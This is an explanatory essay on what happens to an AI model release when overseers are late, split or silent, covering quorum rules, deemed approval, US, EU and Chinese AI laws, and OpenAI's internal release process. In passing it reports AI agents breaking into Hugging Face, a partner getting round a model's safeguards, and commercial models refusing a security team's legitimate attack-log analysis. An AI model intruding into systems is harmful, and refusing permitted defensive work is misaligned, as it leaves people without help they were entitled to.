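# What should happen to an AI release when its overseers fail to act

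## What it means for overseers to fail to act

A release rule sets out who must approve an AI system before its developer puts it to use or offers it to others. An overseer is a person or body, inside the company or in government, whose decision the rule requires. A sign-off is an overseer's recorded decision that the release may go ahead. Overseers are sometimes late, absent, evenly split or silent, and the system is then either released or held back. This result is the rule's default outcome, and every release rule has one, even if it is unwritten.

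Suppose a company's five-member release board has 30 days to review a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. On day 30, two members have approved, one has objected and two have said nothing. May the company release the model?

Whether the overseers' votes amount to a valid decision depends on the approval threshold (how many approving votes a release needs), the quorum (how many members must take part for a decision to be valid) and whether the rule includes a minority veto, which lets fewer than half of the overseers, sometimes one, hold a release. If there is no valid decision, the default outcome applies. Under release by default, the company may release the system unless the overseers object in time. Under hold by default, it may not release the system until they approve it.

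| Rule the company fixed beforehand | Result on day 30 |
|---|---|
| A majority of votes cast approves; quorum of three | Valid approval, 2 to 1 |
| A majority of all five must approve; hold by default | One approval short, so the model stays in |
| A majority of all five must object to stop it; release by default | Two objections short, so the model goes out |
| Any one member can hold the release | The single objection holds it |
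| Quorum of four | No valid decision, so the default outcome applies |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator with five seats, once produced almost exactly this vote. Two commissioners left before it decided a case against Flotill Products, and the one replacement declined to take part, having missed the oral argument. The other three split 2 to 1 on one of the charges. An appeals court refused to enforce that part of the order, reasoning that "two of five is too few." The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967), holding that unless a statute provides otherwise, a majority of the members is a quorum and a majority of that quorum can act for the whole body. Statutes often do provide otherwise. The Federal Maritime Commission, for example, could act only on a unanimous vote of its quorum, so a 2 to 1 vote would have failed there.

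The effect of the two members' silence also depends on whether they attended the meeting. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Robert's Rules of Order, a widely used manual of meeting procedure, explains that an abstention has no effect if a motion needs a majority of the votes cast, but works as a "no" if it needs a majority of the members present. The Delaware Code requires a majority of the members present for company boards, unless the company has chosen a stricter rule. Two approvals therefore fall short if the silent members attended, because five directors were present, but are enough if they stayed away, because only three were. If the board never met and voted by email instead, UpCounsel's *Section 141(f) of the Delaware General Corporation Law* explains that every member has to consent, so either member's silence is enough to block the release.

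### Silence, evidence and deadlines

Administrative law has long had rules for when officials don't answer. Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma, in *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law* (2020), distinguish a positive fiction, also called deemed or tacit approval, under which silence past the deadline counts as approval, from a negative fiction, under which it counts as refusal. They write that no legal system uses only one of the two. Poland uses the positive fiction for selected matters. According to the Polish government's *Silent Approval Procedure*, an application in these matters counts as approved if the authority neither decides nor objects within the statutory deadline.

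Under the negative fiction, the law treats an authority's silence as a tacit rejection. The applicant still has no permit, but *Failure to Act*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, notes that the applicant can challenge the rejection in court without waiting for an express decision. A developer whose release is held by default, without being treated as rejected, may have nothing to appeal against.

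Release by default need not involve deemed approval, as US merger review shows. Companies planning a large merger must usually wait 30 days. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the wait ends automatically, with no formal notice of clearance, unless the agencies ask for more information or sue. The companies are then "free to close their deal", in the FTC's words, but nobody has approved it. The law firm Freshfields describes letters in which the FTC told merging companies that its investigation was still open and that they would close "at their own risk". The difference could matter to an AI developer after an accident, because only deemed approval would give it an approval to point to.

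A default outcome is also easy to confuse with a burden of proof, which settles who must supply the evidence. In frontier AI, that evidence may be a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence such as test results, that a system is safe to deploy in a specific setting. Developers supply safety cases (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Suppose the company in the opening case delivers a complete safety case on day 1 and two of the five members never open it. The company has met its burden, but the default still decides what happens on day 30. Similarly, the merging companies must file the papers, and a lack of response then favours them.

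A deadline alone does not set a default for what happens if the overseer misses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) describes how the US Congress hurries its regulators. The mildest way is a nonbinding time frame, such as the "sense of Congress" that immigration applications should take no more than 180 days. Hard deadlines are firmer, but several studies found that agencies miss them much more often than they meet them, and on average a deadline speeds up a rule by only a few months. Congress can also add a "hammer", a fixed consequence for missing the date. Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, certain disposal methods became illegal if the regulator had not issued rules for them in time. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the regulator's draft rules became final if it missed the deadline.

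When a rule requires approval but sets no consequence for missing the deadline, a missed deadline in practice means a hold by default. *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014) describes a White House office that had at most 120 days to approve or reject draft food-safety rules but kept them for a year.

### Why overseers don't decide

An overseer may lack the time or the staff. The FTC said it sent its warning letters because a "tidal wave" of filings was straining its capacity to investigate before the deadlines. More reviewers, a longer window, or a way to identify the cases that need little attention would help with that, but pressure alone probably wouldn't. The Congressional Research Service cites a case study in which hammers made an agency act quickly, but the agency neglected other duties, passed decisions down to junior staff and had too little time for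 some of the science.

Absence and vacancy are a different problem, because the remaining overseers may be willing to act. At one Delaware company, the only remaining director on a three-seat board, named Farley, issued himself 25 million shares and an annual salary of $150,000. A Delaware court found that he could not validly do so, because one director out of three was not a quorum and a sole remaining director could not avoid the quorum requirement by signing a written consent. The case shows the risk of letting whoever is left decide. Naming alternates in advance or requiring the company to fill empty seats quickly deals with absences without giving one person control of the board.

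When a vote ties, the members have done their work, and more time may not change the result. Five voting members can't tie on a yes-or-no question, but four can. In the opening case, the vote would have been 2 to 2 if one of the silent members had objected. A majority means more than half, so a tie defeats the motion. The wording of the motion therefore matters, because a tie on "shall we release?" blocks the release, while a tie on "shall we hold?" doesn't. Under Robert's Rules of Order, a presiding officer who belongs to the body may vote whenever that vote would affect the result, either by breaking a tie or by creating one. Such a casting vote settles a tie but doesn't help an overloaded board.

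Sometimes the overseers can't decide because the developer hasn't given them what they need. Merger law deals with this by extending the waiting period. In an example from the federal rules, reprinted by CustomsMobile, the agency asks both companies for more information on day 26. One replies on day 35 and the other on day 44, so the waiting period ends on day 74, thirty days after the last reply. Without such a provision, a developer whose release goes ahead by default when overseers fail to act would gain by answering slowly. But an overseer that can pause the waiting period whenever and as often as it likes could hold up a release forever.

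An overseer may also stay silent on purpose, sometimes to block a decision. The White House office that Farber and O'Connell describe delayed the food-safety rules for a year while it met industry and public interest groups, and let them proceed only after removing some of the testing and monitoring requirements. Whatever its motives, the office blocked the rules for that year without anyone having to sign a veto. Other overseers may keep quiet to avoid blame. A member who approves a model may have to answer for the harm it does, and one who objects may have to answer for lost sales, so a member may say nothing in the hope of avoiding both. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that a supervisor's decisions not to act should be recorded and reviewed like any others. They also warn that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever decision is easiest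 to defend.

These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Thirty extra days help a reviewer with too many files, but they also let a stalling reviewer delay the release further. Deemed approval prevents reviewers from blocking a release by doing nothing, but it also approves systems that an understaffed office never got to.

### Wrong releases and wrong holds

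When overseers fail to act, the default outcome may still be the right one. If it isn't, the result is either a wrong release, where a sound review would have held the system, or a wrong hold, where a sound review would have released it. By this definition, a reckless release is wrong even if it happens to harm nobody. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a trade-off in setting the trigger for a stop, since a low trigger disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through. A board's approval threshold shifts its error rates in much the same way.

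Wrong holds are harder to see because the people who would have benefited may never find out. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability. If well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, the hold delays the defenders more. A July 2026 incident illustrates how a hold could hurt defenders. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company's response team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The commercial models it tried first refused, apparently because the material looked like an attack. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. No release board had withheld a model in this case, but a hold on GLM 5.2 would have deprived the team of the tool it ended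 up using. Commey cautions that this unequal delay doesn't make release the better choice in general, since opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses can outweigh the benefit to defenders.

### What counts as a release

"Release" covers several steps, starting with internal use, in which only the developer's own staff and software run the model. A limited preview opens it to selected outsiders. General access opens it to the public through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to the model. In the last step, the developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places such options on a spectrum from fully closed to fully open, where "fully open" means that the training data and code are also available.

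In a staged release, a developer limits who can use a model, or which functions it offers, before releasing it generally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners evaluated in controlled settings first. Broader access and an API followed, and the weights came last. The intervals between stages vary widely. Commey counts 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and the publication of its largest weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. A board with a 30-day window for each step would have had to decide early to keep to Moonshot's schedule.

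There are good reasons for a release rule to cover internal use, even though many people would not call that a release. OpenAI's investigation traced the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to a research model that existed only inside the company, so a rule that began at public launch would not have covered it. Developers may also keep more of their strongest systems in-house. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. According to Ziosi and colleagues, far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on external releases.

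The steps also differ in what a developer can take back. It can shut down an internal model or withdraw a preview. With hosted access, it can monitor use and revoke access. This control is the purpose of what *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), summarising earlier work by Shevlane, calls structured access. Withdrawing access stops further use, but it doesn't reverse harm the model has already done, and a rival may already have trained its own model on the hosted model's outputs. A developer can't withdraw published weights, because copies stay in circulation. Users can also remove the safeguards, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back.

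So the board's 30 days may concern a decision that the company can correct in an afternoon, or one that it can never correct. The default outcome can also be a partial release. For models of medium risk, Tse and colleagues list hosting through an API while the developer is still evaluating the release of the weights, and a rule could make that the default when the board misses its deadline. The rule would also have to state which step each sign-off covers, since the two members who approved in the opening case may have had a hosted preview in mind.

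## What AI laws and government reviews do when the reviewer is silent

Most AI laws don't specify what happens when a reviewer doesn't answer, so a reader has to infer the default from the rest of the text, starting with what the developer must do before release. If the developer needs an approval, it can't release the system until it gets one. If it only has to give notice, grant access or publish a report, it can release the system once it has done so, even if the reviewer never responds. The developer can also go ahead when officials have the power to prohibit a release but haven't used it.

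Two other clauses are easy to skip. The penalty clause shows which conduct costs the developer money, and this can differ from what the main duty suggests. The saving clause, usually near the end, preserves officials' powers under other laws, which may still let them stop a release that this law allows.

### A worked example

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, is less strict than it looks. It would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights and all the software needed to run them at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. The NSA would then share guidance meant to "inform voluntary vendor actions".

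The bill requires the developer to hand over the model but doesn't require anyone to approve it. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), points out that release doesn't depend on the NSA finishing its tests and that the bill has no provision for tests still under way after 21 days. If the agency never examines the model, the developer may release it after 21 days. This is release by default, and even an objection from the agency wouldn't prevent it.

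Under the penalty clause, anyone who violates the access duty would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". Read literally, a developer who gave access on time owes nothing, even if the guidance never comes. But a developer who gave access three days late has violated the duty, and its fine runs until the guidance arrives. If the NSA then said nothing for 30 days, the developer would owe at least $3 million. The developer could avoid this by withdrawing the model and handing over access within seven days of a notice from the Attorney General. The drafters probably didn't intend the agency's silence to affect the two developers so differently, but the wording allows it.

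The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which would set its own quorum in bylaws and decide by a majority of those present and voting. The Board would only develop best practices and the tests for deciding which capabilities make a model risky enough to fall under the law. A lack of quorum couldn't hold up a release, but it could leave developers unsure whether the access duty applied to them.

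### Executive Order 14409

The main American review procedure in force is voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several departments to design a framework through which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set by officials. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that a draft Trump abandoned in May had a 90-day window.

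The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. A model could therefore leave government review and still be weeks away from public release. The 30 days also limit how long the government has access, but they don't set a deadline for an answer. The order has no provision for a review that finishes late or produces no reply, and it sets no time limit for the NSA's director to decide whether a model is covered.

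A developer who hears nothing may go ahead, because nothing in the order makes release depend on a reply. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* also concludes that the government gets no veto over launches and that developers keep control of the timing. The law firm adds that the voluntary terms may well become part of procurement standards and contracts. A company that sells to the government might then have to follow them.

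Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so an agency can't cite the section as its authority for demanding a licence. It can still rely on another law, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that a developer could enforce against the government in court, so a developer who had waited 40 days for an answer would have no claim under the order for the extra ten days.

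The framework was meant to supply the details and was due on 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Officials finished it that month but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covers. He also asked who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the government has written a rule for late answers, it is most likely in the framework, where developers outside the arrangement can't check it.

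### The Fable 5 directive and the GPT-5.6 preview

The saving clause proved important ten days after Trump signed the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic received from the Commerce Department on 12 June. By Anthropic's account, the letter ordered it to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone within hours.

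The government didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on export controls, under which the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter. Such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement, without the usual public rulemaking. Officials had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time they had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

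A licence requirement reverses the effect of government silence. Anthropic was free to offer the models until the letter required it to get permission before giving foreign nationals access. From then on, silence would have kept the models offline. Export licensing also has a rule for silence from other departments that the Commerce Department consults on an application. Under Executive Order 12981 of 1995, a consulted department has 30 days to make a recommendation. If it misses the deadline, it is treated as having no objection, though the applicant still needs the licence.

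It is less clear that export law reaches this far. It covers model weights most easily, but Anthropic's weights stayed on its own servers, so a control on them would have affected its foreign employees and not its ordinary users. The government could also treat dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, as controlled technology. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely is an export. Export controls haven't traditionally applied to foreign customers of American online software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

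The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Both sides signalled that they wanted a quick settlement, and the government later lifted the directive. Because the government acted without a published standard, other developers have little idea what would prompt another letter or how to get one withdrawn.

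OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came after the letter, since GPT-5.5 was still the company's flagship in mid-June. OpenAI first released it as a limited preview at the government's request, then released it widely after the government reportedly approved. Under the order, OpenAI could have declined the request or ended the preview on its own schedule, but it had seen a competitor lose two models in an evening. On 4 August, five Democratic senators sent a letter complaining of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office. The letter followed what Gillibrand's office called haphazard responses to models from both companies.

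When a reviewer is silent, the law still allows the release, at least until an official invokes another power. For the largest American developers, though, silence has probably become closer to a hold. A developer who releases without an answer has no approval to point to if officials object later, much like the merging companies that received the FTC's warning letters. Developers may prefer waiting a few more weeks to risking a sudden shutdown.

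The evidence for this is thin because the government responded in both cases. It sent Anthropic an order, and it asked OpenAI for a limited preview before reportedly clearing the wider launch. A better test would be a developer that submits a model, hears nothing for 30 days and releases it anyway. A smaller company might also reason differently from OpenAI, particularly if its model falls below the classified threshold.

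The directive also worked only because Anthropic hosted the models itself. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that relies on stepping in after a release has much less control over open-weight models, and missing a review has worse consequences.

### Bills in Congress

Warner's later bill, with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, up from 21 days in his July bill. If the Board failed to act within those 45 days, the developer would have to keep waiting only if the law also required the Board's approval for release.

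On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Under this procedure a bill passes unless at least one senator objects, so silence counts as agreement. Senator Ted Cruz objected, so the bill did not pass (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Cruz was negotiating a different bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

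When the government has the power to block a release, the developer can normally proceed until the government acts. The negotiators could reverse this by requiring the developer to wait for a government test. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, but the senators hadn't settled how much power the government would have. They also hadn't published a text, so it isn't known what the draft would do about a missed deadline, or whether a blocking order would stay in force during a lawsuit. If it did, a slow court would prolong the hold without ruling on it. The FRONTIER Act, a separate proposal, would limit that risk with orders that expire.

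The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Cruz said that the senators had no agreement yet and that the committee could take up the bill only after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an older bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in federal testing before deploying an advanced system. The effect of a slow tester under such a rule depends on what counts as taking part, which a drafter can define. If handing over the model is enough, the developer can deploy it even if the tester never responds, but if the tests must be complete, the tester can block deployment by not finishing them.

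### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has the clearest deemed approval in AI law, but it covers tests, not releases. Developers of systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or policing, may want to test them on real people before selling them. The Act's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* governs these tests when they take place outside a regulatory sandbox, a test environment that an authority supervises.

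The developer sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, both the test and the plan count as approved. But in countries whose national law doesn't provide for tacit approval, the developer still needs an authorisation, however long it takes.

A company that sends the same plan to authorities in two countries could therefore be allowed to start testing on day 31 in one country but not the other. In a country like Poland, which limits tacit approval to selected matters, the company would have to check whether those matters include AI testing plans.

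Deemed approval under Article 60 permits only a test, which may last up to six months and be extended once for six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions apply even if nobody at the authority has read the plan, and Article 76 lets the authority suspend or end the test if the developer breaks them. Approving a test plan unread is therefore less dangerous than approving an application for general release unread.

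The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It replaces parts of the first two paragraphs of Article 60 but leaves the paragraph with the 30-day rule unchanged. Article 60 now also covers high-risk AI in some products that already fall under EU safety laws, so an authority's silence can now count as approval for tests of more kinds of system. The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

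For another group of products, including vehicles and aircraft, the Omnibus takes the opposite approach. Under the new *Article 60a* (2026) of the European Union's AI Act, each country may choose whether to allow real-world tests outside a sandbox. If it does, the developer and the authority must agree on a testing plan. Article 60a imports many of Article 60's conditions but omits the 30-day rule, so an authority's silence can hardly count as agreement, and the test must wait. If a country adopts no framework for these tests, they are blocked before any developer applies.

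The different treatment seems sensible for a car that might hit a bystander who never consented to the trial, although that reason isn't in the article. The AI Act therefore has no single default, even for real-world testing. Sandboxes follow the same pattern as Article 60a, since the developer and the authority must also agree on a plan.

### General-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act has no such approval step for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. A developer must document its model. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it and reduce those risks. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the systemic-risk criteria. The developer does not have to wait after notifying the Commission and may release the model without a reply. The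 Omnibus leaves these duties unchanged.

The Commission can later require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This resembles the American position after the Fable 5 letter, except that the AI Act itself grants the power. European law is thus stricter about prior permission for a six-month trial of hiring software than for the release of a frontier model. One explanation is that the Act regulates high-risk systems by their use, and a general-purpose model doesn't yet have a single use for an authority to approve.

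A finished product built on such a model may still need approval. The Omnibus makes the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems before they go on the market. This applies if the Act requires an outside assessment and the same company developed both the model and the system. The new paragraph sets no deadline for the AI Office, so the system stays on hold until the assessment is finished. The Omnibus has also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, so this hold will matter little until they apply.

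Elsewhere the Omnibus does give the AI Office a deadline, but it attaches no consequence to missing it. When a national authority suspects that a company has broken the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office then has four months to announce whether it will use its powers or explain why not. If it misses the deadline, the product stays on the market, and its users might suffer from the delay.

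### State laws and China's filing system

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. It mainly requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* (2025), from Senator Scott Wiener's office. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach.

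State frontier laws generally let a developer publish its report on a new model before or at release, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the report comes out at release, an official could first read it after the model is available, so there is no review period to miss. The Great American AI Act, the federal draft that the Forum compares with these laws, would keep the same timing and wouldn't hold releases for review either, but it would require developers to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

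In China, as in the United States, the written rule and the practice differ. Under the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing procedure comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. Under the written rule, then, release is the default.

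Chinese regulators have expected companies to complete a filing before launching a public generative AI service. The 2022 rules give officials 30 working days to record a complete filing, but they don't treat the filing as approved if officials take longer, so in practice the company keeps waiting for its filing number. The 2023 measures don't apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China.

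### The defaults compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Bill" and "draft" mark proposals that aren't law.

| Rule | Reviewer | Window | Result of silence | Who may block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other federal agencies | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Release | Nobody under the order; agencies keep their other powers |
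| US export-control letter, as probably used against Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Takes effect at once | Hold on the access it covers, until the department grants a licence or lifts the requirement | Commerce Department |
| Warner's July bill | NSA | Access at least 21 days before release | Release, if the developer gave access on time | Nobody; the Attorney General can seek fines over late or missing access |
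| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Federal government; testing body unsettled | None published | Probably release until the government acts | Federal government, subject to a court challenge |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 (tests only) | National market surveillance authority | 30 days | Deemed approval, or a hold where national law has no tacit approval | The same authority, which can also stop a test later |
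| EU AI Act, Article 60a (tests only) | National authority for the product | None set at EU level | Hold | The same authority, by not agreeing to the plan |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | None before release | Release | The Commission, afterwards |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No approving body | None | Release | Nobody before release |
| China's filing system, public generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China | 30 working days for a complete filing | Hold in practice | Cyberspace Administration of China |

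## What AI companies' own release rules do when a signatory is silent

Most AI laws let a developer release a model without an answer from the government, so the decision usually rests on the company's own rules. Large developers publish these rules as safety frameworks, which describe how they test for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they require and, sometimes, who decides. OpenAI's rules need the closest reading because in 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained written commitments about who can stop its releases.

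### OpenAI's advisory group and chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release and some agents it uses only internally. Before a release, staff test the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. If the model reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas, the group also assesses the planned safeguards. It can recommend the release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

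The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". If the group is late or silent, the chief executive can release the model anyway. The framework sets no deadline for the group's recommendation, but a deadline would add little because the chief executive doesn't have to wait for it.

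The framework also doesn't set a quorum or a voting rule for the group. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a split among the members can't cause a deadlock, but the framework doesn't name a substitute for an absent chair. The company's leadership appoints the chair and the members. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* points out that the framework doesn't identify them, so an outsider couldn't tell whose advice was missing.

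The chief executive's silence has the opposite effect, because the model can't be released until someone decides to release it. The delay probably won't last, since the chief executive can designate someone else to make that decision.

A model that reaches the High threshold must still have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A chief executive who released one without the group would also have to meet that condition, but would be the only judge of whether the company had met it.

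In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Under this framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. The company also documents why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". The document refers readers to the older framework for who decides on a deployment, and it adds no vote, quorum or deadline for release decisions.

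This second document carries the legal risk. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that breaching it exposes the company to penalties under SB 53. Releasing a model without hearing from the advisory group probably wouldn't be a breach, given the "filibuster" clause. But releasing one with no written justification on file would be much harder to defend.

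### Must the board's committee approve a release?

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The directors must act to use any of these powers, so if they say nothing, the chief executive's decision stands.

OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the public benefit corporation that develops and sells the models. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The two attorneys general secured safety commitments before agreeing not to oppose the change. The committee stays with the nonprofit, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission,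 not shareholders' financial interests.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. But the committee has to use this power, and nothing in the press release suggests that a model has to wait if the committee doesn't meet or can't agree.

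OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the same power in paragraph 11. In paragraph 9, OpenAI goes further and promises a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice", over the company's actions on safety and security. Any release covered by that right would be on hold until the committee approved it. Delaware's press release doesn't mention the right, but according to Not For Private Gain, the state's formal Statement of No Objection also provides for it.

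It isn't clear that paragraph 9 covers individual releases. It ties the right to the committee's oversight of "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, which could mean every launch or only the company's launch procedures. The word "effective" is also ambiguous, since a committee that can halt any release might be said to approve, in effect, any release it doesn't halt. But paragraph 9 would then add nothing to paragraph 11, which is a reason to doubt that reading.

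The memorandum is clearer about the effect of silence on other decisions. Under paragraph 7, the company needs the nonprofit's "prior written approval" for six kinds of corporate action, such as selling material assets or changing its mission, so the nonprofit's silence blocks them. Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. It can then consent without a reply, although an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed. The memorandum uses neither arrangement for model releases.

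The advocacy group Not For Private Gain has become less confident about the committee's approval right. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) listed approval rights over safety and security decisions among the gains from the negotiations. Because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract, by September 2026 the group wrote that the committee "supposedly" has an effective approval right. The group also asked OpenAI to release the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Either the contract or the resolution might show whether the committee has that right.

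The best evidence of what happens in practice comes from the May 2026 testimony of Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, in *Musk v. Altman*. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee's questions before a "final review" had ended up delaying a model. He said the company hadn't pushed back.

The delays caused by questions are better evidence that approval is required than the two formal requests are. A question can delay a launch only if the company waits for the answer, which suggests that OpenAI normally holds a model until the committee has finished its review. A request can be refused. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can stop a system, and they expressly exclude people who can only request a delay. Kolter's testimony doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the committee never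 finished a review, since the committee evidently always finished.

When OpenAI restructured, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The testimony that the committee delayed models is some evidence against his claim, but the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

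Whether the committee must approve releases or can only object to them would matter most when it is overloaded. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A backlog delays releases if approval is required, but if the committee can only object, models go out before its members have read the file. Another worry is the committee's independence, because in September every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed a director who will join the committee and attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

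| OpenAI body | Power over a release | If it says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | The chief executive can decide without it |
| Chief executive or designee | Makes the final decision | The model stays in |
| Safety and Security Committee, power to halt | Can require safeguards or stop the release | The release goes ahead |
| Safety and Security Committee, approval right promised in 2025 | Approves actions on safety and security; contract unpublished | The model stays in, if the right covers individual releases |
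| Full board | Can reverse a decision | The decision stands |

### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

The *Preparedness Framework* contains one clear hold that applies by default, without anyone having to object. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, which is above "High", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards for that level. In April 2025 it hadn't specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that threshold.

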